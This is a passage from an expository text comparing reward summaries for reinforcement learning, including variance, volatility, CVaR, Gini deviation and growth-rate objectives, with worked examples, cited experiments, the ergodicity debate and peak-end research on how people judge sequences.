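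Cacciamani, Daluiso and colleagues (2026), in *Time-inhomogeneous volatility aversion for financial applications of reinforcement learning*, point out a link that helps explain the defect. Volatility equals the average squared reward minus J². Among policies with the same average reward, the one with the lowest volatility therefore has the lowest average squared reward. If all runs have the same fixed length, a designer can find the best trade-offs between mean and volatility by maximising an ordinary expected total of the step score

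r − κr²

for a suitable κ, which the designer doesn't know in advance. This step score is concave, but unlike the square root it reaches a peak, at r = 1/(2κ), and then falls. In the example, the two policies tie at κ = 1/18. The peak is then at 9, and rewards of 8 and 10 both score 4.44. With a larger κ, an 8 scores higher than a 10.

The link also explains why P and Q have the same volatility. An expected total of step scores depends only on how often each reward occurs, not on which runs it occurs in. With the square root of the reward as the step score, P and Q both have an expected total of 12.6 over eight steps.

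### A variance penalty in training

Tang and colleagues compared five summaries on a simulated lunar lander with a main engine and side thrusters, training with four random seeds for each summary. The lander earned rewards for approaching the pad, staying upright and landing softly, and lost points for using fuel, drifting away and hitting the ground hard.

| Summary | Behaviour |
| --- | --- |
| Discounted total, γ = 0.99 | Smooth descent with controlled thrust |
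| Discounted maximum, γ = 0.99 | Aggressive thrust, erratic flight, higher risk of a crash |
| Minimum | Cautious descent without sudden changes of thrust |
| Discounted total plus discounted maximum | Similar to the total, slightly more aggressive |
| Discounted total minus variance | Stayed in the air until the run was over |

With the variance penalty, the craft never landed. Tang and colleagues explain that a successful landing brings a very large reward and a failed one brings a very large penalty, so the system avoided both.

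Suppose a craft earns 100 on the step it lands and 0 on every other step, and its score is its total reward minus the variance of its rewards across steps. Landing at step 50 gives a total of 100 and a variance of 196, for a score of −96. Never landing scores 0. Landing at step 100 scores 1, and landing at step 1,000 scores about 90, because the variance falls as the run gets longer. With this penalty, a slow landing scores higher than hovering forever, which scores higher than a quick landing.

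Tang and colleagues report results for only one weight on the variance, and a smaller weight might not keep the craft in the air. If the variance counted for a tenth as much in this calculation, landing at step 50 would score about 80.

They also tested the same five summaries on two simulated walking robots, where subtracting the variance did produce steadier movement. The one-legged Hopper moved with more control but earned slightly lower rewards. The four-legged Ant avoided aggressive movements and its runs lasted longer, though it performed less well overall than it could have. The minimum, which had worked well on the lander, failed on both robots. Hopper's lowest rewards usually came from the penalty for using its joints, so it stopped using them and fell over.

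The results differ because the tasks distribute rewards differently over time. A robot that walks well earns about the same reward at every step, so penalising variance discourages lurching. But a lander earns much of its reward when it lands, so the same penalty discourages successful landings. For such tasks, a designer can measure the spread of something other than the reward, such as tilt or thrust. Nägele and colleagues avoided the problem similarly with their spacecraft, by adding a penalty on speed that did not affect the landing reward.

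### Penalising only what is unpredictable

Vadori and colleagues propose a different remedy. They split each reward into a part that the current state and action predict, r̄(s, a), and a surprise, r − r̄(s, a). The split is an application of a theorem by the mathematician Joseph Doob. The surprises add up to what mathematicians call a *martingale*, a quantity whose next change is always 0 on average. Only the surprises count as risk. Without discounting, the system maximises the ordinary expected total of

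r − (β/2)(r − r̄(s, a))²,

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The program doesn't know r̄(s, a) at the start, so it estimates it during training from the average reward after each state and action.

In the example with 4, 8 and 10, the state and action determine every reward, so there are no surprises and the penalty is 0. The 4-and-10 policy therefore wins for every β.

The fuller version of the example adds a noisy policy that looks safe but isn't. It earns 4 in the bad state and 8 in the good one, plus random noise with a variance of σ². The policy without noise earns 2 and 10. Both average 6. The variance per step is 4 + σ² for the noisy policy and 16 for the other, so the noisy policy counts as safer if σ² is below 12. Yet its rewards could be arbitrarily low, while the other policy never earns less than 2. The penalty on surprises is proportional to σ² for the noisy policy and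 0 for the other.

Vadori and colleagues tested the idea on an investor with a safe asset and a risky one. The interest rate on the safe asset changed with the state of the market, but the investor always knew it before deciding. As they strengthened an ordinary variance penalty, the trained system stopped investing in either asset, because changes in the interest rate also counted as variance. With the penalty on surprises, it moved its money from the risky asset to the safe one.

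In another test, a robot crossed a grid of 16 squares, and each of its moves had a 50% chance of going in a random direction. As β rose, it kept further away from a square with a reward of −20. It accepted a loss of 6 rather than walk next to that square and risk the larger loss.

However, this penalty does not apply to swings that the system can predict. Policy Q alternates between 10 and 0 by a fixed rule, so it incurs no penalty. Neither does a vacuum cleaner that takes long breaks on a schedule, if the schedule is part of the state. Even policy P avoids the penalty if the state records the result of the coin toss, because every reward is then predictable.

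Predictability here also covers only one step. When the system moves at random between a state worth 4 and a state worth 10, nobody can predict its reward two steps from now, but the penalty is still 0 because the reward in each state is certain. This suits an investor who objects to making a decision without knowing its result, but is little help to someone who has to live with the swings in reward.

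### A separate target for each step

Cacciamani and colleagues, who all work at the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, take a middle course. They replace the single average J in volatility with a target for each step. For step i, the target r̄ᵢ is the average reward at that step over all runs that last that long. The penalty is the expected value of

Σ γⁱ⁻¹(rᵢ − r̄ᵢ)².

A planned pattern of high and low rewards now goes unpenalised if it is the same in every run. What counts is whether a given step turns out differently from one run to the next. Policy P therefore pays the full penalty, and policy Q pays nothing:

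| What the variance measures, per step without discounting | P | Q |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance from the run's own mean | 0 | 25 |
| Distance of the run's mean from the overall mean | 25 | 0 |
| Distance from the overall mean (volatility) | 25 | 25 |
| Distance from the average for that step | 25 | 0 |
| Surprise, if the state shows how the coin fell | 0 | 0 |

A simulation by Cacciamani and colleagues supports using a separate target for each step. A trader has to sell a million shares within five days. Large sales depress the price, while waiting exposes the trader to movements in the market. A trader who cares only about risk should therefore sell everything at once. But this concentrates the loss in the first step, and a penalty on ordinary volatility discourages such uneven results. Even when that penalty was very strong, the trained system never sold everything immediately. With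 a target for each step, the trained policies ranged from equal daily sales, for a trader indifferent to risk, to a complete sale in the first step.

A task with two steps isolates the same effect. The system picks a number a, the first reward is random with mean a and variance a², and the second reward is 1 minus the first. The total is always 1, so the return variance is 0 whatever the system picks. Choosing a = 0 removes all randomness and gives rewards of 0 and 1. Choosing a = ½ makes the two average rewards equal but leaves them random. Ordinary volatility is lowest at a = ¼, a compromise between the two. With separate targets, the penalty is 2a², so the best choice is a = 0.

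Separate targets work less well when the length of a run is uncertain. Cacciamani and colleagues used a grid with a goal worth 35, traps worth −35 and a reward of −1 for every other step. Runs lasted at most 35 steps, and the robot took a random action on 8% of moves. With a weak penalty, it took the shortest route to the goal, but with a very strong one it headed straight for a trap. That choice makes some sense, because staying well away from the traps for all 35 steps would also have earned about −35, and sometimes less.

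With a penalty of medium strength, the robot went through the narrow gap between the traps, stopped short of the goal and made two needless moves, each reducing its total reward by 1, before it finished. It probably did this partly because random moves delay some runs. If the target for the fourth step were high, every delayed run would fall far short of it and add a large penalty. If the target were low, earning 35 at the fourth step would be a large deviation. The robot is very likely to reach the goal within six steps even if a random move interferes, so the target for the sixth step can be high, and finishing then brings little penalty.

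Cacciamani and colleagues tried penalising unexpectedly high rewards less severely, and then replaced the squared penalty with an exponential one. Both versions still produced needless moves at some penalty strengths. They found these moves by solving the small grid exactly. Their method for larger problems uses neural networks and has difficulty finding such slight improvements in score, so they suggest that it may behave sensibly in practice. This protection is weak because it depends on the optimiser failing to find the policy that scores best.

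## Rewarding steadiness from one run to the next

Some owners see only the total of each run. How the rewards rise and fall along the way doesn't matter to them, but they do mind if one run returns far less than another under the same policy. Their concern belongs to the across-run summary, whose default is the expected value, E[G], where G is the return of a run. Five common alternatives are:

- *mean minus variance*: E[G] − λ × Var[G], where the *return variance* Var[G] is the average squared distance of a run's return from the mean return, and λ is a positive weight;
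- *mean minus Gini deviation*: E[G] − λ × GD[G], where the *Gini deviation* GD[G] is half the average gap between the returns of two independent runs;
- *CVaR at level α*, short for conditional value at risk: the mean of the worst fraction α of returns;
- *exponential criterion*: (1/λ) log E[exp(λG)], which is cautious for negative λ and risk-seeking for positive λ;
- *chance of clearing a threshold*: the probability that G is at least c.

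### One choice under five criteria

Suppose one policy always returns 40. Another returns 60 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1, so its return has a mean of 54, a variance of 324 and a Gini deviation of 5.4.

| Criterion | Setting | Sure 40 | Gamble | Preferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean minus variance | λ = 0.01 | 40 | 50.8 | Gamble |
| Mean minus variance | λ = 0.05 | 40 | 37.8 | Sure 40 |
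| Mean minus Gini deviation | λ = 1 | 40 | 48.6 | Gamble |
| Mean minus Gini deviation | λ = 3 | 40 | 37.8 | Sure 40 |
| CVaR | α = 0.5 | 40 | 48 | Gamble |
| CVaR | α = 0.1 | 40 | 0 | Sure 40 |
| Exponential criterion | λ = −0.01 | 40 | 52.1 | Gamble |
| Exponential criterion | λ = −0.05 | 40 | 38.6 | Sure 40 |
| Chance of clearing c | c = 50 | 0% | 90% | Gamble |
| Chance of clearing c | c = 40 | 100% | 90% | Sure 40 |

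Every criterion can produce either choice, so the parameter value matters as much as the formula. The variance penalty switches to the sure 40 when λ passes about 0.043, and the Gini penalty when λ passes about 2.6. CVaR switches at α = 0.3, and the exponential criterion at a λ of about −0.047. An owner can probably choose α or c directly, by saying what share of bad runs matters or how much is enough, but the three versions of λ have no such everyday meaning.

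CVaR at α = 0.5 averages the worst half of the runs. That half contains the 10% that return 0 and another 40% that return 60, so the average is 48. At α = 0.1, CVaR includes only the failed runs, so it is 0.

The exponential criterion uses every run but gives bad ones more influence. At λ = −0.05, a run that returns 0 contributes about 20 times as much to the average of exp(λG) as a run that returns 60. If returns follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then E[exp(λG)] = exp(λμ + λ²σ²/2). Taking the logarithm and dividing by λ gives

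μ + λσ²/2.

*Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023) omits the factor of one half from this formula, which doubles the penalty on variance. For other distributions, the formula is a good approximation only when λ is close to 0. For the gamble, it gives 52.4 at λ = −0.01, where the true value is 52.1, and 45.9 at λ = −0.05, where the true value is 38.6.

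Strong caution can make the size of a prize almost irrelevant. At λ = −0.05, a 10% chance of returning 0 caps the exponential criterion at about 46, even if the other 90% of runs return a million, so a guaranteed return of 47 would score higher. CVaR at α = 0.1 gives the same gamble a score of 0, so even a guaranteed return of 1 would beat it.

A threshold has the opposite problem, because it can reward recklessness. With c = 50, a 1% chance of 60 ranks above a certain 49, and missing by 1 is no better than missing by 1,000. Once a return is certain to clear the threshold, further gains add nothing to its ranking. This suits few owners except those with a debt to repay or an exam to pass.

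### A gamble that can only help

A variance penalty has the same defect across runs as within one. A gamble with a 10% chance of 10 and otherwise 0 can never do worse than a sure 0. But the gamble has a mean of 1 and a variance of 9, so at λ = 0.2 it scores 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, which is lower than the sure 0's score of 0.

A smaller λ only moves the problem to larger prizes, because the penalty grows with the square of the prize while the mean grows in proportion to it. At λ = 0.001, a 10% chance of winning any amount above about 1,111 still scores lower than a certainty of winning nothing.

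The exponential criterion avoids this, because raising the return of any run raises the score. CVaR and the chance of clearing a threshold can stay the same when a run improves, but they can't fall. For example, at α = 0.1, CVaR gives both the sure 0 and the 10% chance of 10 a score of 0.

The Gini deviation avoids the defect when λ is at most 1. For two independent runs with returns G₁ and G₂, the average of the two minus half the gap between them is the lower of the two. Averaging over all pairs gives

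E[G] − GD[G] = E[min(G₁, G₂)].

At λ = 1, the score is therefore the expected return of the worse of two runs. For the 40-or-60 choice, both runs of the gamble return 60 with probability 0.81, so the gamble scores 0.81 × 60 = 48.6. When λ is between 0 and 1, the score is a weighted average of the worse run's expected return and the ordinary mean. Improving any run can't lower either of them, so it can't lower the score.

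Above λ = 1, the ordinary mean gets a negative weight and the defect returns. The 10% chance of 10 has a Gini deviation of 0.9, so at λ = 1.2 it scores 1 − 1.08 = −0.08, below the sure 0. Keeping λ at or below 1 also limits how cautious an owner can be, because the 40-or-60 gamble then scores at least 48.6 and the objective never chooses the sure 40. An owner who wants the sure 40 needs a λ above about 2.6, where the objective rejects any free prize if the chance of winning it is below about 61%.

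### Learning with a Gini penalty

*An Alternative to Variance* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes replacing the return variance with the Gini deviation, mainly because variance is sensitive to scale. The Gini deviation grows in proportion to the rewards, as the mean does, so the same λ ranks policies the same way at every scale. Variance also squares the returns, which makes the learner's estimates noisy.

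The standard deviation is always at least √3 times the Gini deviation. Luo and colleagues state this bound for the variance, which is incorrect, because returns spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a variance of about 0.08 and a Gini deviation of about 0.17.

Luo and colleagues first tested their method in a maze on a 6 by 6 grid. Each move gave a reward of −1, except that moving onto one red square gave −15, −1 or 13, with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, which also averages −1. The shorter route to the goal crossed the red square, and a slightly longer one avoided it. They tried 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 for λ and settled on 1.2. The Gini deviation is about 6.7 for a policy that crosses the red square once, so even at λ = 1 the longer route scores higher if it takes no more than six extra moves.

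Luo and colleagues compared their method with three that penalise return variance and one that penalises reward volatility, the spread of single-step rewards. They first set the reward at the goal to 20, then raised it to 40. The safe route's return variance is 0 in both cases, but the most direct of the variance methods did well at 20 and worse at 40, and another never learned to reach the goal at either level. They attribute the difference to the squared returns, which their own method doesn't use.

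The volatility method found the safe route when the goal reward was 20 but failed when it was 40. With λ = 0.2, it turned the reward of 40 into about −281 at the start of training. Wandering for all 100 steps of a run scored about −95, so the best policy was to avoid the goal.

The second test used a lunar lander that got 100 points for coming to rest. Landing on the right also added random noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 90, so a cautious lander should land on the left. None of the variance methods learned a reasonable policy, although one learned to land and then lost the skill. The volatility method also failed to land. The Gini method earned about as much as a learner with no penalty and landed on the left more often.

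Luo and colleagues again blame squared returns, but the variance objective itself may also be at fault. Suppose a landing counts as 100 and everything else as 0, and a learner has just begun to land in 10% of its runs. Its mean return is 10 and its variance is 900, so if λ is above about 0.011, it scores lower than a learner that never lands. A variance penalty can therefore make a learner's first successes lower its score, even though a learner that always landed would have no variance. With a Gini penalty, the same first successes raise the score whenever λ is at most 1.

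Luo and colleagues tested three simulated robots, adding noise to the reward in part of the space. Their Gini method earned more than the methods based on return variance and spent less time in the noisy part. The volatility method also learned to avoid the noisy part on all three robots. In two further tests, the noise shrank as the robot moved forward, and only the Gini method clearly tended to move forward. They left out other robots because even learners with no penalty failed on them once the noise was added.

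The noise in these tests was symmetric, with gains and losses equally likely, so the tests don't show how the method treats a gamble that can only help. The method also needs a whole batch of runs (50 in the maze and 30 for the lander) before each update, because it sorts them by return to estimate the distribution.

### The cost of looking only at bad runs

CVaR and the Gini penalty both rank the runs from worst to best and weight them by rank. With the Gini penalty at λ = 1, the weight falls steadily from 2 for the worst run to 0 for the best. With CVaR at α = 0.1, each run in the worst tenth has a weight of 10 and every other run has 0.

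A learner trained on CVaR therefore learns only from its worst runs. In a batch of 50 runs at α = 0.1, the worst five determine the update, and the other 45 serve only to identify them. To base an update on 50 bad runs, the learner has to collect 500. An estimate from five runs has about three times the random error of one from 50 equally variable runs.

A second problem appears when success is rare. Suppose a run returns 10 if the system reaches its goal and 0 if it doesn't. As long as at least a tenth of runs fail, the worst tenth contains only failures, and CVaR at α = 0.1 is 0. Improving from 5% success to 85% therefore doesn't change the learner's score. The score starts to rise only above 90% success, and reaches 5 at 95%.

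A designer can reduce both drawbacks by starting with α = 1, where CVaR is the ordinary mean, and lowering it as the system improves. Adding some of the mean to the objective also helps, because every run then affects the objective. Either change makes training less cautious than the owner's stated goal, at least for a while.

### Rewards that multiply

The five criteria treat each run's return as final. If an owner reinvests each round's proceeds in the next, gains and losses multiply instead of adding up. In *The Ergodicity Problem In Economics*, the physicist Ole Peters (2019) illustrates the difference with a bet on repeated tosses of a fair coin. Each head raises the gambler's wealth by 50%, and each tail lowers it by 40%.

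The expected gain is 5% per round, since the average of 1.5 and 0.6 is 1.05. But one head and one tail, in either order, multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of about 5% per round. Someone who starts with 100 has 225, 90, 90 or 36 after two rounds, each equally likely. The average is 110.25, yet three of the four outcomes are losses.

The gap widens with time. After 100 rounds, expected wealth is about 131 times the starting amount, while median wealth is about 0.5% of it. Only about 14% of gamblers are ahead. Expected wealth is high because a few gamblers make enormous fortunes.

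What an objective does with this bet matters most when the system can choose its stake. Suppose it can bet any share of its wealth in each round. "Typical growth" below is the rate that almost every run approaches in the long term:

| Share staked | Expected growth per round | Typical growth per round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 0% |
| A quarter | 1.25% | 0.6% |
| Half | 2.5% | 0% |
| All | 5% | −5.1% |

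In this bet, a system that maximises expected wealth stakes everything in every round, while one that maximises typical growth stakes a quarter of its wealth.

The bet also shows how variance can lower growth directly. Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Beyond expected value*, work with a standard model of random growth in continuous time, with average growth rate μ and variance σ² per unit of time. In the long run, almost every path grows at a rate of

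μ − σ²/2.

For the coin bet, this gives 0.05 − 0.45²/2, or about −5.1% per round. The growth rate falls by half the variance as a matter of arithmetic, even if the owner doesn't dislike risk.

### The dispute over time averages

Peters generalises from this bet. He calls a quantity *ergodic* if its average over time in one run equals its expected value over all possible runs. Wealth in the bet isn't ergodic, and a gambler lives through only one sequence of tosses, so Peters considers the expected value of wealth the wrong guide.

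He proposes ranking choices by how fast wealth grows over time, as *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (Peters and Gell-Mann, 2014) had proposed earlier. The right measure of growth depends on how wealth changes. It is the change per unit of time in wealth itself if gains add up, as wages do, or in the logarithm of wealth if gains multiply. Each measure is ergodic for its own kind of process, so maximising its expected value also maximises growth over time.

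Peters accepts using the expected value when many people pool their winnings. Two gamblers who toss separate coins and split their combined wealth equally after each round lose only about 0.2% per round in the long run. Three gain about 1.6%, and larger groups get closer to 5%. Someone who owns a thousand trading programs that share one account therefore has a better case for maximising expected wealth than someone who owns one.

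Under *expected utility theory*, the account of choice based on von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, a person would also refuse the original bet if their utility were the logarithm of their wealth, as Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738. Peters himself calculates that the bet lowers expected log utility by about 0.05. The dispute is about why anyone should use the logarithm. In the usual account it describes a person's attitude to risk, while Peters derives it from the way wealth multiplies.

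In *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, Peters and Adamou (2018) extend the link to other kinds of growth. For a broad class of wealth processes, they find a function of wealth whose changes have the same distribution at every moment and don't depend on earlier changes. Someone who uses this function as a utility and maximises its expected value also maximises long-run growth. The function is linear for gains that add and logarithmic for gains that multiply. The square root, which Gabriel Cramer suggested in 1728, fits a process in between.

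*Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* (Doctor, Wakker and Wang, 2020) rejects the claim that expected utility theory assumes ergodicity. They argue that the theory ranks probability distributions and can do so for a decision made only once. An expected utility is only a way to rank the options, so it doesn't have to be something that anyone receives.

They also give an example in which the average growth rate is a poor guide. A person with $10,000 faces one of two processes for three rounds. Process A divides wealth by 1,000 every round, which leaves a tiny fraction of a cent. Each round, process B multiplies wealth by 10, except for a 1 in 10,000 chance that it multiplies wealth by 10 to the power of −200,000. The probability that B leaves the person with $10 million is above 99.9%. Yet A has the higher average growth rate, because B's rare disaster is so extreme.

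Over tens of thousands of rounds, B's disaster would almost certainly strike, and A would then leave more. So the growth rate gives the right ranking for the distant future but a misleading one for three rounds. Expected log utility also ranks A first, because it is the same calculation. But expected utility theory allows other functions, such as the square root, which ranks B well ahead. Peters's argument is strong when there are many rounds, but an objective for a short task needs a different justification.

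Doctor and colleagues add that people spend throughout their lives and want to avoid large temporary drops in income, rather than simply maximising their wealth at the end of life. Much like a final-state score, a growth rate doesn't reflect such drops.

*Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2019) reports an experiment, led by Oliver Hulme in Copenhagen, that tested whether people adapt to the way their wealth changes. The same people chose between gambles that changed their wealth by fixed sums in one part, and by fixed proportions in the other. According to Peters, they started each part with about $150 and made 312 choices in each. They were more cautious when the gambles multiplied their wealth, and their caution was close to the level that maximises growth.

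Doctor and colleagues dispute that reading. Only ten of the 312 rounds in each part counted towards the payment, but the analysis treated every round as if it paid out separately. Multiplying gambles are also harder to assess, which could make people more cautious for a different reason. Either way, the experiment is about how people behave, so it can't settle what objective a designer should give a machine.

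The two sides often lead the designer to the same program. If the reward for each step is the change in the logarithm of wealth, the intermediate values cancel, and the undiscounted total is the logarithm of final wealth divided by starting wealth. An ordinary learner that maximises the expected total then maximises growth. A side effect is that the system refuses any bet that could lose everything, however unlikely the loss and however large the prize, because the logarithm falls without limit as wealth approaches 0.

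Changing the reward doesn't remove every gap between a single run and the average across runs. Under the earlier Coin policy, a run's average over time is either 10 or 0, never the expected 5, even though the rewards are additive. Peters and Adamou exclude such cases by requiring the same growth rate in every run. A designer who faces such a case still has to choose a summary across runs, such as CVaR or the mean.

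### A growth term for unknown rewards

The logarithm works when the designer knows that rewards multiply. Sheng and Baumann want a method for cases where nobody knows how rewards build up. They maximise a mixture,

(1 − λ) × expected discounted total + λ × long-run growth rate,

where λ lies between 0 and 1. Since the program can't observe the growth rate directly, it estimates it from N rewards in a row. It adds them up, takes the N-th root of the size of the sum, and keeps the sign. With N = 2, a sum of 100 becomes 10, and a sum of −100 becomes −10.

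They motivate the root with the geometric mean, which measures growth when wealth multiplies. But their version uses the sum of the rewards instead of the ratio between later and earlier wealth, which changes what it measures. In the coin bet, a gambler who starts with 100, wins and then loses ends with 90. The two rewards add up to −10, and the estimate is about −3.2. A gambler who starts with 1,000 and gets the same tosses has an estimate of −10, although both lost wealth at the same rate.

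Unlike a cautious criterion, the root also makes the growth term reward taking risks when things are going badly. With N = 2, a sure gain of 50 scores about 7.1, more than the 5 scored by an even chance of 100 or 0. The order reverses for losses, where a sure −50 scores about −7.1 and an even chance of −100 or 0 scores −5.

Sheng and Baumann compared their method with ordinary learning from several steps at a time (λ = 0). On Lunar Lander, they used N = 2, and every positive λ they tried did better than the ordinary method. On Cart-Pole, where a cart must keep a pole upright, they used N = 5, and most values of λ did better. They judged each version by the distribution of its returns over 100 runs, and report that both the median and the mean improved.

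In the lander comparison, Sheng and Baumann's method used separate groups of rewards while the ordinary method used overlapping ones, so some of the gain may come from that difference. Neither task is known to have rewards that multiply. Cart-Pole gives 1 for each step with the pole upright and −1 when it falls, and Sheng and Baumann describe its rewards as relatively ergodic. The root may have helped simply by shrinking very large rewards and penalties, which can make learning more stable. A task like the coin bet would be a more direct test. Their published code includes one, but the paper reports no results for it.

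## Asking people which sequences they prefer

A designer who doesn't know which within-run summary suits a user can ask the user to compare runs with the same total reward. Someone who only adds up rewards would have no reason to prefer one run, so a clear preference must come from something other than the total. If the runs differ in only one respect, the designer knows that this difference caused the preference.

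Each run below adds up to 30, on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Property | First run | Second run | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evenness | 5, 5, 2, 8, 5, 5 | 5, 2, 8, 2, 8, 5 | Variance of 3 or 6 |
| Order | 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8 | 8, 7, 6, 4, 3, 2 | Rising or falling |
| Worst point | 7, 3, 3, 7, 3, 7 | 7, 5, 1, 5, 5, 7 | Minimum of 3 or 1 |
| Length | 2, 8, 8, 8, 4 | 2, 8, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 5 or 7 steps |

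The two evenness runs have the same first, last, best and worst rewards. The two worst-point runs have the same first, last and best rewards and the same variance. Length can't vary alone, because two runs with the same total but different lengths must have different means (6 and 4.3 here).

Answers to several pairs are more informative together than any single answer. A user who prefers the first run in both the evenness and worst-point pairs may care about the lowest moment or about low moments in general. A user who picks the first evenness run but the second worst-point run probably minds the overall amount of poor work more than a single bad step. The average shortfall below 5 is 1 in the first worst-point run and 0.67 in the second. In the length pair, the shorter run has the higher mean.

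The designer can use the same pairs to measure how strong a preference is. Suppose a user prefers the more even run until the designer has taken 0.5 off every step. If the user's summary is the mean minus λ times the variance, the two runs score equally at that point, so 4.5 − 3λ = 5 − 6λ and λ is about 0.17. The worst-point pair can test this formula, because the formula gives both of its runs the same score. If the user firmly prefers one of them, the formula leaves out something the user cares about.

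The designer should tell users that nothing follows the last step. Otherwise a user may choose a rising sequence because they expect it to keep rising, rather than because they prefer that order. People also make careless choices, so it helps to repeat each pair with different numbers, swap which sequence appears on the left, and allow "no preference".

### How people judge past episodes

Choosing between two rows of numbers is different from judging a past experience. According to the *peak-end rule*, people judge a past experience by roughly the average of its most intense moment and its last one. They largely ignore how long it lasted, a tendency called *duration neglect*.

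*When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) describes an early test in which people read series of discomfort ratings, one for every five minutes of an unpleasant experience. People judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8, although the only difference is five extra minutes of discomfort. The extra rating lowers the peak-end average from 8 to 6, but the plain mean only from 5 to 4.75.

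In their main experiment, 32 male students each held one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In another trial, each held the other hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds and then kept it there for 30 more while the water warmed to about 15 °C, which was still painful. Half had the short trial first. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, 22 of the 32 (69%) chose the long one, even though it involved more total pain.

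The students had also reported their discomfort on a scale from 0 to 14. Of the 21 whose discomfort fell by at least two points in the last 30 seconds, 17 chose the long trial, compared with 5 of the other 11. On average, the students judged correctly which trial had lasted longer, so they hadn't simply forgotten. One student muttered, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense." In a repeat of the experiment without live reports of discomfort, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial.

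Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) recorded patients' pain during 154 colonoscopies (examinations of the bowel with a flexible tube) and 133 lithotripsies (which break up stones with shock waves). Patients' later judgements of total pain correlated with the pain at the worst moment and over the last three minutes. For colonoscopy, *Back to Bentham* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) reports a correlation of 0.67 between the peak-end average and the patient's overall rating, but only 0.03 between duration and that rating. The procedures lasted 23 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 13, so a lack of variation in duration is unlikely to explain the weak correlation.

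A correlation can't show that changing the end changes the memory. Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, therefore ran a randomised trial with 682 patients. For about half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. The results were:

| | Usual procedure | Extended procedure |
| --- | --- | --- |
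| Pain in the last three minutes, 0–10 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Average pain, 0–10 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Duration in minutes | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| Remembered discomfort, 0–10 | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Returned for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

Patients remembered the procedure more favourably when it ended more gently, but the effect on their behaviour is less certain. The difference in return rates was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for medical history, the reason for the procedure and its findings.

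The trial also supports the peak-end rule less firmly than its headline result suggests. Remembered discomfort correlated more strongly with average pain (0.56) than with peak pain (0.44) or pain at the end (0.33). Average pain multiplied by duration was nearly the same for both groups, about 99 and 97, so the group that remembered less discomfort had not suffered more overall.

*All's well that ends (and peaks) well* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 results from this literature. The peak-end measure had a correlation of 0.58 with people's later evaluations (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.66), and the overall mean predicted them about as well. The effects of trend, variability, the first moment and the least intense moment were weaker, and the effect of duration was close to zero. The evidence for duration neglect is therefore stronger than the evidence for choosing the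 peak-end rule over a plain mean.

Both findings have limits. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* reviews studies in which the influence of the peak and end weakened after three to seven weeks. When people in three national samples rated whole days, the average of their feelings, weighted by duration, best predicted their ratings, and they largely ignored how the day ended. Working alongside an AI system all day may be more like this case than like a minute in cold water.

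#### Comparing side by side

The way a designer asks also affects the answer. In unpublished experiments that Kahneman and colleagues mention in their 1997 paper, people who chose between a long and a short profile of discomfort almost always picked the one with less pain. When they judged such profiles one at a time, most followed the peak-end rule and implicitly preferred the one with more pain.

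End-of-session ratings are therefore a poor way to choose between a total and a mean, because people who want less pain overall may still rate the longer session better. Showing users both runs together, with their lengths marked, lets them take duration into account if they care about it. The same 1997 paper suggests asking separately how long an episode lasted and how good it was on average. A designer who wants the total can then multiply the two.

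### Whether a remembered preference should count

If users prefer the longer trial in memory, a designer has to decide whether to give them what they prefer. Kahneman and colleagues argue that they have made a mistake. Their theory starts from *instant utility*, how good or bad an experience feels at a given moment, with 0 as neutral. It has three conditions:

- Adding a neutral period doesn't change the value of an episode.
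- Raising instant utility at any moment never makes the episode worse.
- Replacing one part of an episode with a better part makes the whole better, whatever comes before and after.

These hold exactly when the ranking of episodes follows

∫ v(u(t)) dt,

where u(t) is instant utility at time t and v is a function that never decreases and has v(0) = 0. The first two conditions are enough to rule out the cold-water choice, because adding a painful period can't improve an episode. The third is close to Bowling and colleagues' requirement that the past never reverse a preference between two futures.

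This theory requires a particular answer for only the order pair, where the user must be indifferent. A user may prefer the more even run, because v can rise more and more slowly, like the square root in the earlier step score. Adding a fourth condition, which makes differences in instant utility meaningful, removes v, so the value is the plain total and all four pairs are ties.

In *Well-Being and Time*, the philosopher David Velleman rejects judging a life by its total well-being. He imagines two lives with equal sums of momentary well-being. One begins in deprivation and ends in success and a peaceful retirement, while the other begins happily and ends in misery. He thinks most people would say the first life is better. If well-being simply added up, fifteen good years of childhood would count toward a good life whatever came later, but people don't read the opening of a biography that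 way.

Velleman doesn't think later years simply count for more. He suspects that a politician choosing between ten years of success in his thirties and ten in his fifties, knowing nothing else about the two lives, wouldn't care which he got. The politician would care if the late success rewarded a long struggle and the early success came before a collapse. Velleman also thinks that winning an election after years of effort adds more to a life than winning the lottery, even if both leave the person equally well off at every moment, because winning the election makes the effort worthwhile.

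If Velleman is right, no function F(r₁, …, r_T) of momentary scores can give the value of a life, because the election winner and the lottery winner can have the same scores in the same order. A function of the states themselves could still assign the two lives different values.

Part of the disagreement is about what the momentary scores contain. Kahneman and his co-authors accept that a strenuous walk is less pleasant after a morning of tennis, but they want the score for the walk to include that effect. In the same way, sadness about better days counts at the time someone feels it. Velleman stipulates that the lives in his example have equal scores with all such effects included, and he still thinks one life is better. The main question is whether the order can still matter to a person once its effect on every moment has been counted.

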